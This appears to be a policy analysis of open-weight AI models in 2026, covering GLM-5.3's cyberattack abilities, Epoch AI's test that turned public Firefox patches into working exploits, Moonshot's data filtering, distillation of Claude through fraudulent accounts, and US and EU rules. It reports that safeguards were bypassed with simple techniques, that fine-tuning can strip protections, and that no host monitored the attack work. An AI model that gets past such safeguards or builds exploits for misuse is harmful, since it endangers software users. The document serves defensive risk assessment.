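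Products like these make the lag harder to interpret because the public can download K3 but not Cognition's improved versions of it. A comparison that counts SWE-2.1 as a closed model will credit closed models with progress that began with an open release.

### Can open developers afford to keep up?

The leading closed developers have more computing power, but a follower needs less of it. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ basic calculations and, much less certainly, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower on Epoch AI's index. Followers can use published methods, learn from other models' outputs and skip approaches that have failed for others. These advantages don't help a developer take the lead, so they are a better argument that the gap will stay about the same than that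 it will close.

Paying for the next model is harder. If training costs $300 million and the developer expects to sell 100 trillion tokens, it must add $3 per million tokens to its price to recover the cost. A rival host that downloads the weights has no such cost and can charge $3 less. This may explain why Moonshot requires a separate agreement with large hosts. Shortly after K3's release, however, most hosts on OpenRouter were still charging the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Willison.

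Those prices are low for such a large model. Mozilla found the best open model two points behind Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index at 30% of Fable 5's price. Input costs even less for coding agents, because they resend the same long conversation at every step and Moonshot AI charges only $0.30 per million tokens for text it has recently processed. Moonshot says this rate applies to more than 90% of input in coding work, which lowers the average input price to about $0.57 per million tokens.

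But a model with a low price per token can still be expensive per finished task if it often fails and has to be run again. Closed developers also sell small models, and when Cognition plotted FrontierCode 2.0 scores against the cost of each attempt, the models it named as the best value were all closed: Opus 5.5 at the expensive end, and Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's Luna and Sol at the cheap end. Open models may not stay cheap, either. In August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level, the first list-price increase by an open developer that Mozilla recorded.

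Open developers also miss some of the user feedback that closed ones get, as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out. That feedback could help Moonshot address the weaknesses it admits to. K3 tends to make decisions for the user when a request is unclear, and Moonshot says it is noticeably less pleasant to use than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 did badly on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests how well a model works out what the user wanted but did not write down.

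This argument is plausible but incomplete. Google and Meta have enormous user bases, and their models' scores also fell a long way on FrontierCode 2.0. Cognition, a far smaller company, closed most of the gap between K3 and Opus 5.5 on that test. It attributes most of SWE-2 Flash's improvement from reinforcement learning to better and more varied tasks, which it could choose using its experience of running Devin. Knowing what programmers need seems to matter more than the number of users, and an open developer can learn this through its own products. Moonshot already has a coding tool and paying subscribers.

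Many buyers also don't need the best model. Once an open-weight model can reliably update documentation or review small changes, how far it lags behind closed models stops mattering for those jobs. Open developers will find it hardest to win customers with the largest and least clearly described tasks, who are also likely to pay the most.

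## GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: two ways to reduce the risk of a release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Customers could use it through Z.ai's service, but the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported. In October Moonshot AI had the same worry about Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, and removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data before publishing the weights.

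### How coding practice raised hacking ability

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every gain came from further training, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. The DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai used reinforcement learning in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so AI agents built some. In one workspace, the model had to find out why a machine-learning program was slow, speed it up and show that the output had not got worse. A separate agent graded the attempts. Z.ai accepted a grader's verdict only if the grader passed a correct solution and failed an unfinished one.

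Some of the workspaces rewarded the model for finding security flaws, a skill Z.ai wanted. But the model also got better at turning flaws into working attacks, and Z.ai writes that hacking ability developed "faster than we expected".

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
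| ExploitGym (building attacks, six-hour limit) | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 293 tasks |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was well behind them at building attacks, the skill in which it had improved most. These are Z.ai's own figures, but CAISI also found in September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

ExploitBench is better evidence of the improvement than ExploitGym because it gives every model up to 300 rounds of interaction. For ExploitGym, Z.ai calculated the time limit from each model's usual speed, 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. The note in the model card suggests that the faster model gets more tokens, and so can try more. At those speeds, two hours of writing comes to 828,000 tokens for GLM-5.3 and 288,000 for Kimi K3. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by an Italian technology company, instead interprets the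 limit as giving the models equal numbers of tokens.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on both coding and finding flaws, so its scores don't show how much each kind of training contributed. Coding training probably matters a lot, because Cognition's SWE-2.1 also became much better at hacking through training on programming tasks. But Cognition has trained at least one of its other models for security work, and may have done the same with SWE-2.1.

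The link is also to be expected because repairing a program and building an attack take the same steps. In both, a model reads unfamiliar code, guesses where it goes wrong, runs it and uses the result to improve the guess. An attack usually takes more of these steps. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss on hacking, most failures came from misused tools and abandoned plans, and training on long programming tasks corrects both faults.

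### Two weeks with security partners

During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive functions for these partners and added safeguards against malicious requests. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws that it says its models found in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and offered to scan other projects for their maintainers.

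Z.ai announced the release of the weights on the evening of 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), though noze dates the files on Hugging Face to 25 August. Neither Axios nor IT之家 reports what the partners found, so it is hard to tell what changed in the model during the two weeks.

Later tests suggest that GLM-5.3's safeguards did not make it hard to misuse. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, also used GLM-5.3 for offensive work without a refusal.

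The delay also did not cover GLM-5.3 Flash, which has about 320 billion parameters. Z.ai published its weights under the MIT licence while it was still holding back the full model. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,000 times and the full model 94,000 times. How much the release of Flash undercut the delay depends on how well Flash can hack, and the DeepLearning.AI article gives no scores for that.

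The full model has its own licence, which follows the MIT text almost word for word and adds one condition. A company that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $10 billion over twelve months, must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers, so it could require the largest cloud companies to filter requests or watch for abuse. But smaller hosts and people running private copies need no review, so the condition applies to the companies that were already the easiest to hold to account.

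Running a private copy takes powerful hardware. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, or little more than 2 bits for each of the 753 billion parameters. Epoch AI rented the model from a host instead, and an attacker could do the same.

### From a published fix to an attack on Firefox

When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, the new code often becomes public days or weeks before users receive it in an update. This interval is called the patch gap. During it, anyone can compare the old and new code and work out what was wrong, while nearly all users still run the old version.

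Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tries to disguise security fixes by describing them as ordinary improvements, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*. It also normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. But the changed code is still public, and these models are best at reading code.

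In October Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the experiment, which covered the six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model got the browser, a few simple tools and whatever information was public on the day of release. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and let it work alone for up to 48 hours. It had to produce a web page that could take a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

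GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, at about $1,000 in computing for each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. A criminal with such a page could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, or about $17,000 per version. Part of that paid for a realistic offline environment and preliminary tests, which a real attacker might not need. A first attack would probably still cost much more than $1,000, and later ones would get cheaper.

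The six successes are not independent either, because every attack on the most recent versions combined a flaw from the patch gap with the same unpublished flaw. Closing the patch gap or fixing the unpublished flaw would have stopped these attacks. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it, so the next attacker will have to find another.

Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on them. Ament and colleagues are not very reassured, because better instructions or a stronger model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, might succeed.

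No host, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers had presented it as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. Companies that rent out open-weight models could in principle monitor them as Anthropic monitors Claude. In this case, either nobody was monitoring or the monitoring missed two days of work on an attack.

### Anthropic's tests with closed models

Anthropic had given its own models a similar task in June, with their safeguards switched off. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) used 18 security fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. A model first had to crash the old version in a way that did not crash the fixed version, which proved that it had found the right flaw. It then had to turn the crash into an attack that read a protected file.

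| Model | Flaws it could trigger (of 18) | Working attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Opus 4.5 | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview built its first attack in just under an hour and all eight in about twelve hours. The models differed much more in how well they built attacks than in how well they triggered flaws, as GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did in Z.ai's table.

GLM-5.3's six out of six and Mythos Preview's eight out of 18 come from different tests, so they don't show that GLM-5.3 is better. Anthropic chose the flaws and counted each one, while Epoch AI let the model attack any flaw and required only one successful attack per version. In other ways GLM-5.3's test was harder, because it had to recognise which changes were security fixes and get through the whole browser's defences, whereas Anthropic tested the JavaScript engine by itself. A fair comparison would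 put both models through both tests. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 trails closed models by six to seven months at hacking, which suggests that Mythos Preview would do better.

Xiao and colleagues also tested 21 flaws in Windows, whose source code is private, so the models had to work from the compiled program before and after each fix. Mythos Preview took full control of the machine through eight of the flaws, at about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 came close but never did. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to lead to attacks, and Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14. Such ratings are based on a human attacker with limited time. Epoch AI has not tried open-weight models on private code, but expects the threat to grow there too.

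For the Firefox fixes in Anthropic's test, the median patch gap was 19 days. An attacker who needs two days to build an attack would have 17 days to use it. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, which cuts those 17 days to at most five for any fix included in the next update, plus however long people take to restart their browsers. Many other programs are much slower. With Windows Autopatch, one of the faster ways for a company to install updates, a machine may not have to restart until day 11.

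Ament and colleagues want developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to move them from test versions to the main release faster. In an open-source project, secrecy keeps outside programmers from checking a fix, and faster updates leave less time for testing. Both measures still look worthwhile for serious flaws when an attack costs about as much as a laptop.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

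Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with far more reinforcement learning, covering hundreds of kinds of work. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training before it released the weights. This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's frankness about this unusual for a model launch, and few developers do publish a score they have deliberately lowered.

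The filtering offset only about a sixth of the increase from the new training. Without it, the training would have added 57.5 points to K3's score, and the filtering removed 9.5 of them. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, because the filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%.

An attacker can make up for some of that by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 81% chance of success, two attempts would succeed 96% of the time, which is more than the unfiltered model achieves in one. In practice, a model may fail some tasks however often it tries. But where filtering has only made success less frequent, a second attempt undoes much of the effect.

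Outsiders can test the released model but not the version that scored 90.5%, so they have to rely on Moonshot's account of how much capability it removed. The released model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

K3.1 Pro starts from K3, so the filtering presumably affected only the added training and left in place whatever K3 had learned about attacks from its original data. Coding also remained one of the main things Moonshot trained for, so the added training still developed most of the skills an attack requires. GLM-5.3 became better at building attacks than Z.ai had intended, probably partly because of its long debugging tasks, which filtering out attack material would not have removed.

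### Why biology is easier to filter than code

The best evidence for filtering comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had removed text on dangerous biology. The models knew much less about the subject but were otherwise as capable as models trained on unfiltered data. More importantly for open weights, the missing knowledge was hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

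*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and later studies. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works badly against general tendencies such as toxicity and against very narrow topics, and it can also fail for reasons nobody fully understands. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss found its filtering ineffective. Comparisons are difficult because developers rarely report how much data they removed.

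For hacking, the survey treats the question as open, because attack and defence rely on much of the same knowledge. There are several reasons to expect worse results than in biology.

Most chatbot users would never notice if the model lacked detailed virology, but a code model needs to know about memory errors, network protocols and the ways programs fail, because programmers need all of this to write safe software. The developer can remove only the small amount of text that is specifically about attacks, and a capable model may be able to infer much of that from the rest.

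A filtered code model can also check its work within seconds by seeing whether an attack on a program succeeds, whereas someone trying to make a pathogen needs a laboratory and weeks of waiting to learn whether a step was right. This fast feedback makes the missing skill easier to restore, since anyone with the weights can train the model by rewarding successful attacks. The model might need no written examples of hacking, just as R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples.

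The last difficulty is that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt. This weakness matters more for code than for biology, because a public security fix is this kind of information. In the Firefox study, GLM-5.3 did not need to remember the flaws from training, because Mozilla's code showed it where to look.

Moonshot's filtering may still help, because some knowledge used in attacks is specialised, such as how to get around a particular browser's protections, and a model that lacks it may stall at the hardest stage. K3 could find its way through simulated networks but failed to use any of ExploitBench's flaws to run its own code, so the stages seem to need partly different skills. Researchers could measure how much protection filtering gives by training two copies of a code model, one with the attack material and one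 without, and counting how many steps of further training the filtered copy needs to catch up. They should also test both copies on defensive work. Hugging Face got through its investigation in July because GLM-5.2 understood attack commands, and a heavily filtered model might have been less useful.

### Safeguards that resist fine-tuning

A developer can also try to protect a model after it has learned something dangerous. "Unlearning" methods train the model to lose that knowledge. Tamper-resistant training also simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights to make such fine-tuning less effective.

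Casper and colleagues are cautious about both approaches. Knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, which is why *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data before training. And with enough data and training, they write, people can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this require a lot of both.

Almost any criminal group could pay $500 for the computing needed to restore a model's hacking skill, while few apart from governments would pay $5 million. But the cost has to deter everyone who might share the altered weights, because once one copy is published, others can use it without paying to restore the skill themselves.

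Code models pose a further problem because honest customers such as Cognition also want to fine-tune them. A safeguard that blocked further training in programming would remove one of the main reasons to download the weights, but allowing that training would probably let the hacking skill return.

### What a head start is worth

Unlike filtering, delay and early access leave the model unchanged and give defenders time to fix their software. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which had uncovered more than 10,000 flaws by the time GLM-5.3 was released five months later. Mozilla, one of those defenders, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous fourteen months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

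Yet GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of Firefox that autumn. In November, a new closed model found 81 more flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Early access had removed hundreds of ways into the browser but not all of them, and an attacker needs only one. Fixing many flaws at once also gives attackers more published fixes to study, so early access helps most with software that updates quickly and least with medical devices and industrial equipment, which may wait months for a maintenance window.

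Z.ai's two-week delay was short compared with the time a fix can take to reach users. If a partner had found a Firefox flaw on the first day of the delay and Mozilla had published a fix on the second, the 19-day gap that Anthropic measured means users would have received it on day 21, a week after the weights came out. Weekly updates improve the timing for Firefox, but companies often take weeks or months to repair other software. Most of defenders' head start over GLM-5.3 came from the five months when only closed models could do this work.

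A delay also gives a developer time to watch how people use a model and revise its safeguards or its plans before the weights are public, which is why Casper and colleagues recommend releasing in stages. Z.ai made this harder by announcing the length of the delay at the start, because acting on a bad result would have meant publicly missing its deadline. It could have promised to release the weights once fixes for the serious flaws its partners found had reached most users. That would have slowed it relative to Moonshot and DeepSeek, which had made no such promise.

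## How the United States, the European Union and China treat open weights

Z.ai decided how long to hold back GLM-5.3, and Moonshot decided what to filter out of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Governments also want to influence such releases, for reasons of safety, security and trade that are often confused. Safety policy aims to prevent misuse of a model, whoever built it. Security policy aims to avoid hidden flaws in a rival country's technology, or dependence on it. Trade policy aims to protect a country's own companies. A measure that serves one of these aims may do nothing for the others.

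### From monitoring to encouragement

The first big US review of open weights focused on safety. President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to conduct it in October 2023, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The NTIA assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models and older tools. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the models then available or to rule out restricting later ones. It advised the government to gather evidence, set thresholds for particular risks and be ready to act, possibly by limiting access, if a model crossed one.

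That advice works only if the government learns of a danger before the weights are public. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 after its release. CAISI and AISI published their joint results on Kimi K3 four days before the weights came out, but a warning then would have worked only if Moonshot had been willing to heed it.

In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of some very powerful closed models. *The open-weight paradox*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the rule excluded published weights. The rule also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have narrowed the controls. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

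*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published that July, went further and encouraged open models. It let developers decide whether to release weights, but argued that open models had strategic value because they could become world standards in business and research. It proposed helping start-ups and academics get computing power and encouraging small businesses to adopt open models. It also told CAISI to examine Chinese models for security flaws and political bias. The plan therefore supported open weights mainly for trade and influence, and it assumed that the leading open models could be American.

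### What Washington could do about Kimi K3

A year later the leading open models were Chinese, and American companies were adopting them because they were cheap. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials had considered several restrictions in 2025, but colleagues who feared slowing innovation blocked them all. Some of those colleagues, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by the time Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, and officials were considering the restrictions again.

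| Measure | Who would have to comply | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade blacklist (the Entity List) | Companies that export US goods or technology to the listed firm | Z.ai listed since January 2025; no listings over distillation by mid-October 2026 |
| Procurement ban | Government agencies and their suppliers | In two bills, neither of them law by mid-October |
| Security warning | Nobody, since it is advice | Issued in September 2026, but about distillation |
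| Liability for hosts | US companies that host Chinese models | Considered in 2025 and dropped |
| Limits on renting out chips | Exporters and data centres abroad | In force since 19 November 2026 |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the most prominent supporter of blacklisting. He wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, responded to the general push for restrictions by saying that the leading closed developers wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad limits on open models, according to Lawfare. Both sides have commercial interests, since a ban would help OpenAI and Anthropic,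 while Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

The Entity List restricts what US companies may export to a listed firm, and downloading that firm's published weights sends nothing to it. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from an American website while the department had Z.ai on the list. This suggests that Americans can still get a listed firm's published weights without a licence, contrary to Axios's claim that a listing would effectively cut off access.

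A listing would have more effect where a company needs a contract with the developer. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with it, and an American cloud company might be unwilling to sign one with a listed firm. Smaller hosts and people with private copies need no such agreement.

### Buyers, hosts and warnings

Procurement bans have a clearer target, because the government can refuse to pay for a product. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October. The bill would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

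Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would apply a similar rule to the Defense Department. The section names ten companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and covers models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

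The rule on derived models would affect a lot of American software. Cognition built SWE-2.1 on Kimi K3, so the rule would presumably exclude it. Nvidia's Olympiad models are harder to classify, because Nvidia fine-tuned them on solutions written by DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models. Someone would have to decide how much Chinese output makes a model "substantially" derived, and a supplier may not know what went into the model it bought. Zhou expects that companies with government customers may avoid Chinese models altogether, which would extend the ban's effect to private business without a law requiring it.

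The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the CCP spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models. They compare the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They acknowledge that a model is harder to deal with, since people can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They first recommend building an American alternative and finding out which models companies are running. Both are more practical than removal, but an inventory can cover only companies that know which models they use and are willing to report them.

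In 2025 the White House considered an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. This would have been close to a ban, because no one can honestly guarantee the security of any language model, Chinese or American, and cautious hosts would have stopped offering Chinese models. Some of their customers would have moved to hosts abroad or to the Chinese developers' own services, which would have put more American data on Chinese computers. Large companies could have run the weights themselves.

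Government warnings are not legally binding, though a company's lawyers may treat them as instructions. In 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered a warning that would have discouraged companies from using Chinese models. In September 2026 the NSA and two other agencies instead issued an advisory on distillation, and its main recommendations were for US AI companies.

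None of these measures would do much about misuse. The House committees cite break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. An American procurement ban would not have kept that tool from the attacker. Measures based on a model's country of origin also do not cover equally capable open models from American companies. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and allowing them onto the market only if they pass. This would be fairer and better aimed at safety, but it would still apply to companies that sell or host a model in the United States, and someone who had already downloaded a failing model could keep it.

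### The voluntary framework leaves open models out

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration set up a safety review for closed models, in which companies can voluntarily submit a model to the government before release. The framework's text is not public, but according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released.

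National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told reporters that the June executive order behind the review also includes "open-source scanning and deconfliction" (Semafor, *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models*). He did not explain what that involves. It may mean searching open-source software for flaws, which is different from reviewing a model's weights.

A voluntary review suits companies that want the government's goodwill. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios the review "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, said leaving out open models could give Chinese developers a boost. The boost is probably small while the review stays voluntary, because American developers can skip it too.

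The government has much more power over a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The letter was enough to cut off access because everyone reached the models through a company that had to obey it. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at certain chokepoints, because developers cannot control the weights once they publish them.

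### The charge that Moonshot copied Claude

Much of the summer's argument was about trade. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 (Chiacu, Reuters). Kratsios acknowledged that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is common and often permitted, and objected only to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". The administration thus distinguished authorised use from use through fraudulent accounts and disguised connections, so it could accuse Moonshot while still supporting open models.

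Anthropic had already said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Fortune (2026). Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million of these exchanges, aimed at skills such as reasoning, coding and tool use, according to DW. In April, Kratsios promised a crackdown in a memo, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*.

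DeepSeek taught R1's reasoning to six smaller models with only 800,000 examples, so 3.4 million exchanges could supply a lot of useful training data. But the count does not show how many of the exchanges Moonshot trained on or how much they improved its models. Anthropic's February figures also came five months before K3, so they cannot show that Moonshot copied Fable 5.

The most detailed government account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. It accuses six developers of extracting billions of tokens from US models since late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and says that Moonshot used significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train K3. It says the companies hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations", switched routes automatically when a provider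 blocked one, and shared premium subscriptions to save money. It calls distillation the core of these companies' development.

The agencies have not published the data behind these findings, and some details are inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek distilled several US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the models they list include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, and R1 had been public since January. Later versions of DeepSeek's models may explain some of this, but the dates cannot all be right. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose Apache 2.0 licence lets people use it freely.

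The charge against Moonshot may still be true. The agencies may have good evidence that they cannot reveal, and Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service, but outsiders have little evidence to check. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT models. Even if the charge is true, the public evidence does not establish that distillation is the core of these companies' work. DeepSeek published experiments showing large gains from reinforcement learning, and others have repeated the method on smaller models.

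China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and said that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry also said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, accused Washington of double standards and threatened to retaliate against sanctions. The ministry is right that Americans distil Chinese models, as Nvidia researchers have openly trained models on the outputs of R1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. However, the MIT licence on models such as R1 allows this, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid what Anthropic says Moonshot did. The ministry's comparison would rebut a claim that distillation is always wrong, but Kratsios had not made that claim.

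### Making distillation harder

Closed developers can act without waiting for a law. Zhou describes the steps that Anthropic reported in October. Users can no longer alter conversation history in ways that helped them extract Claude's reasoning, and older models cannot read newer models' reasoning. A two-stage detector looks for bulk extraction. Suspected accounts get lower limits, then bans, and Anthropic charges for some malicious requests even when they return nothing usable.

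Anthropic says that these steps cut the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%, and that it banned tens of thousands of accounts. It puts the detector's false-positive rate below 0.1%. Even a rate that low could affect many honest users, because they greatly outnumber distillers. If a detector with a rate of 0.1% checked 10 million honest accounts and 20,000 distillers, and caught every distiller, it would also flag 10,000 honest accounts, a third of all those flagged. Anthropic acknowledges that the measures can disrupt legitimate use and cost it revenue.

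The NSA and its partners also advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, to make the stolen data less useful. This is riskier than a ban, because a customer flagged by mistake would get worse code without being told. If only one company protects its models, distillers can switch to another company's, so Anthropic has urged its competitors and the cloud platforms to add protections too.

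There are signs that the measures work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. An unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. This explanation comes from only one source, but it also suggests that Z.ai had been relying on distillation. Sacks has suggested that such defences reduce the need for the government to step in.

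Blocking distillation slows the development of new models but doesn't affect those already released. K3's weights contain whatever Moonshot learned from Claude, and they have been public since 27 July, five days after Kratsios made his accusation.

### Chips in Thailand

Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules bar from sale to Chinese companies, and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He published no documents. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that when Moonshot released the weights, it had not said which chips it used to train K3. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it, according to Stan (2026) in *White House*.

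Buying restricted servers is legally different from renting time on someone else's. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, which the Select Committee on the CCP welcomed as the end of a loophole in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). If it was a loophole, at least some of the renting had probably been legal.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the United States now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China. It also requires a licence to export such chips to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers.

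This may be the strongest measure the United States has taken against Chinese open-weight developers, although the rule does not mention open weights. Sources told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. With a year between releases, the lag behind closed models would grow for an extra six months, unless a rival released a comparable model in the meantime. That would give defenders more time to fix software. But the rule would slow Moonshot's safest models as much as its most dangerous ones, and it gives Chinese companies another reason to switch to domestic chips. Alibaba and Huawei had hardware ready to run K3 within a day or so of its release, though running a model is much easier than training one.

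### The European exemption for open-source models

The European Union regulates open models directly. Since August 2025, its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. The Act treats European and foreign developers alike if they put a model on the European market.

| Duty of the developer | Ordinary open-source model | Any model classed as posing systemic risk |
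|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators | Lifted | Required |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Lifted | Required |
| A representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Lifted | Required |
| A policy for respecting EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| A public summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Never applied | Required |

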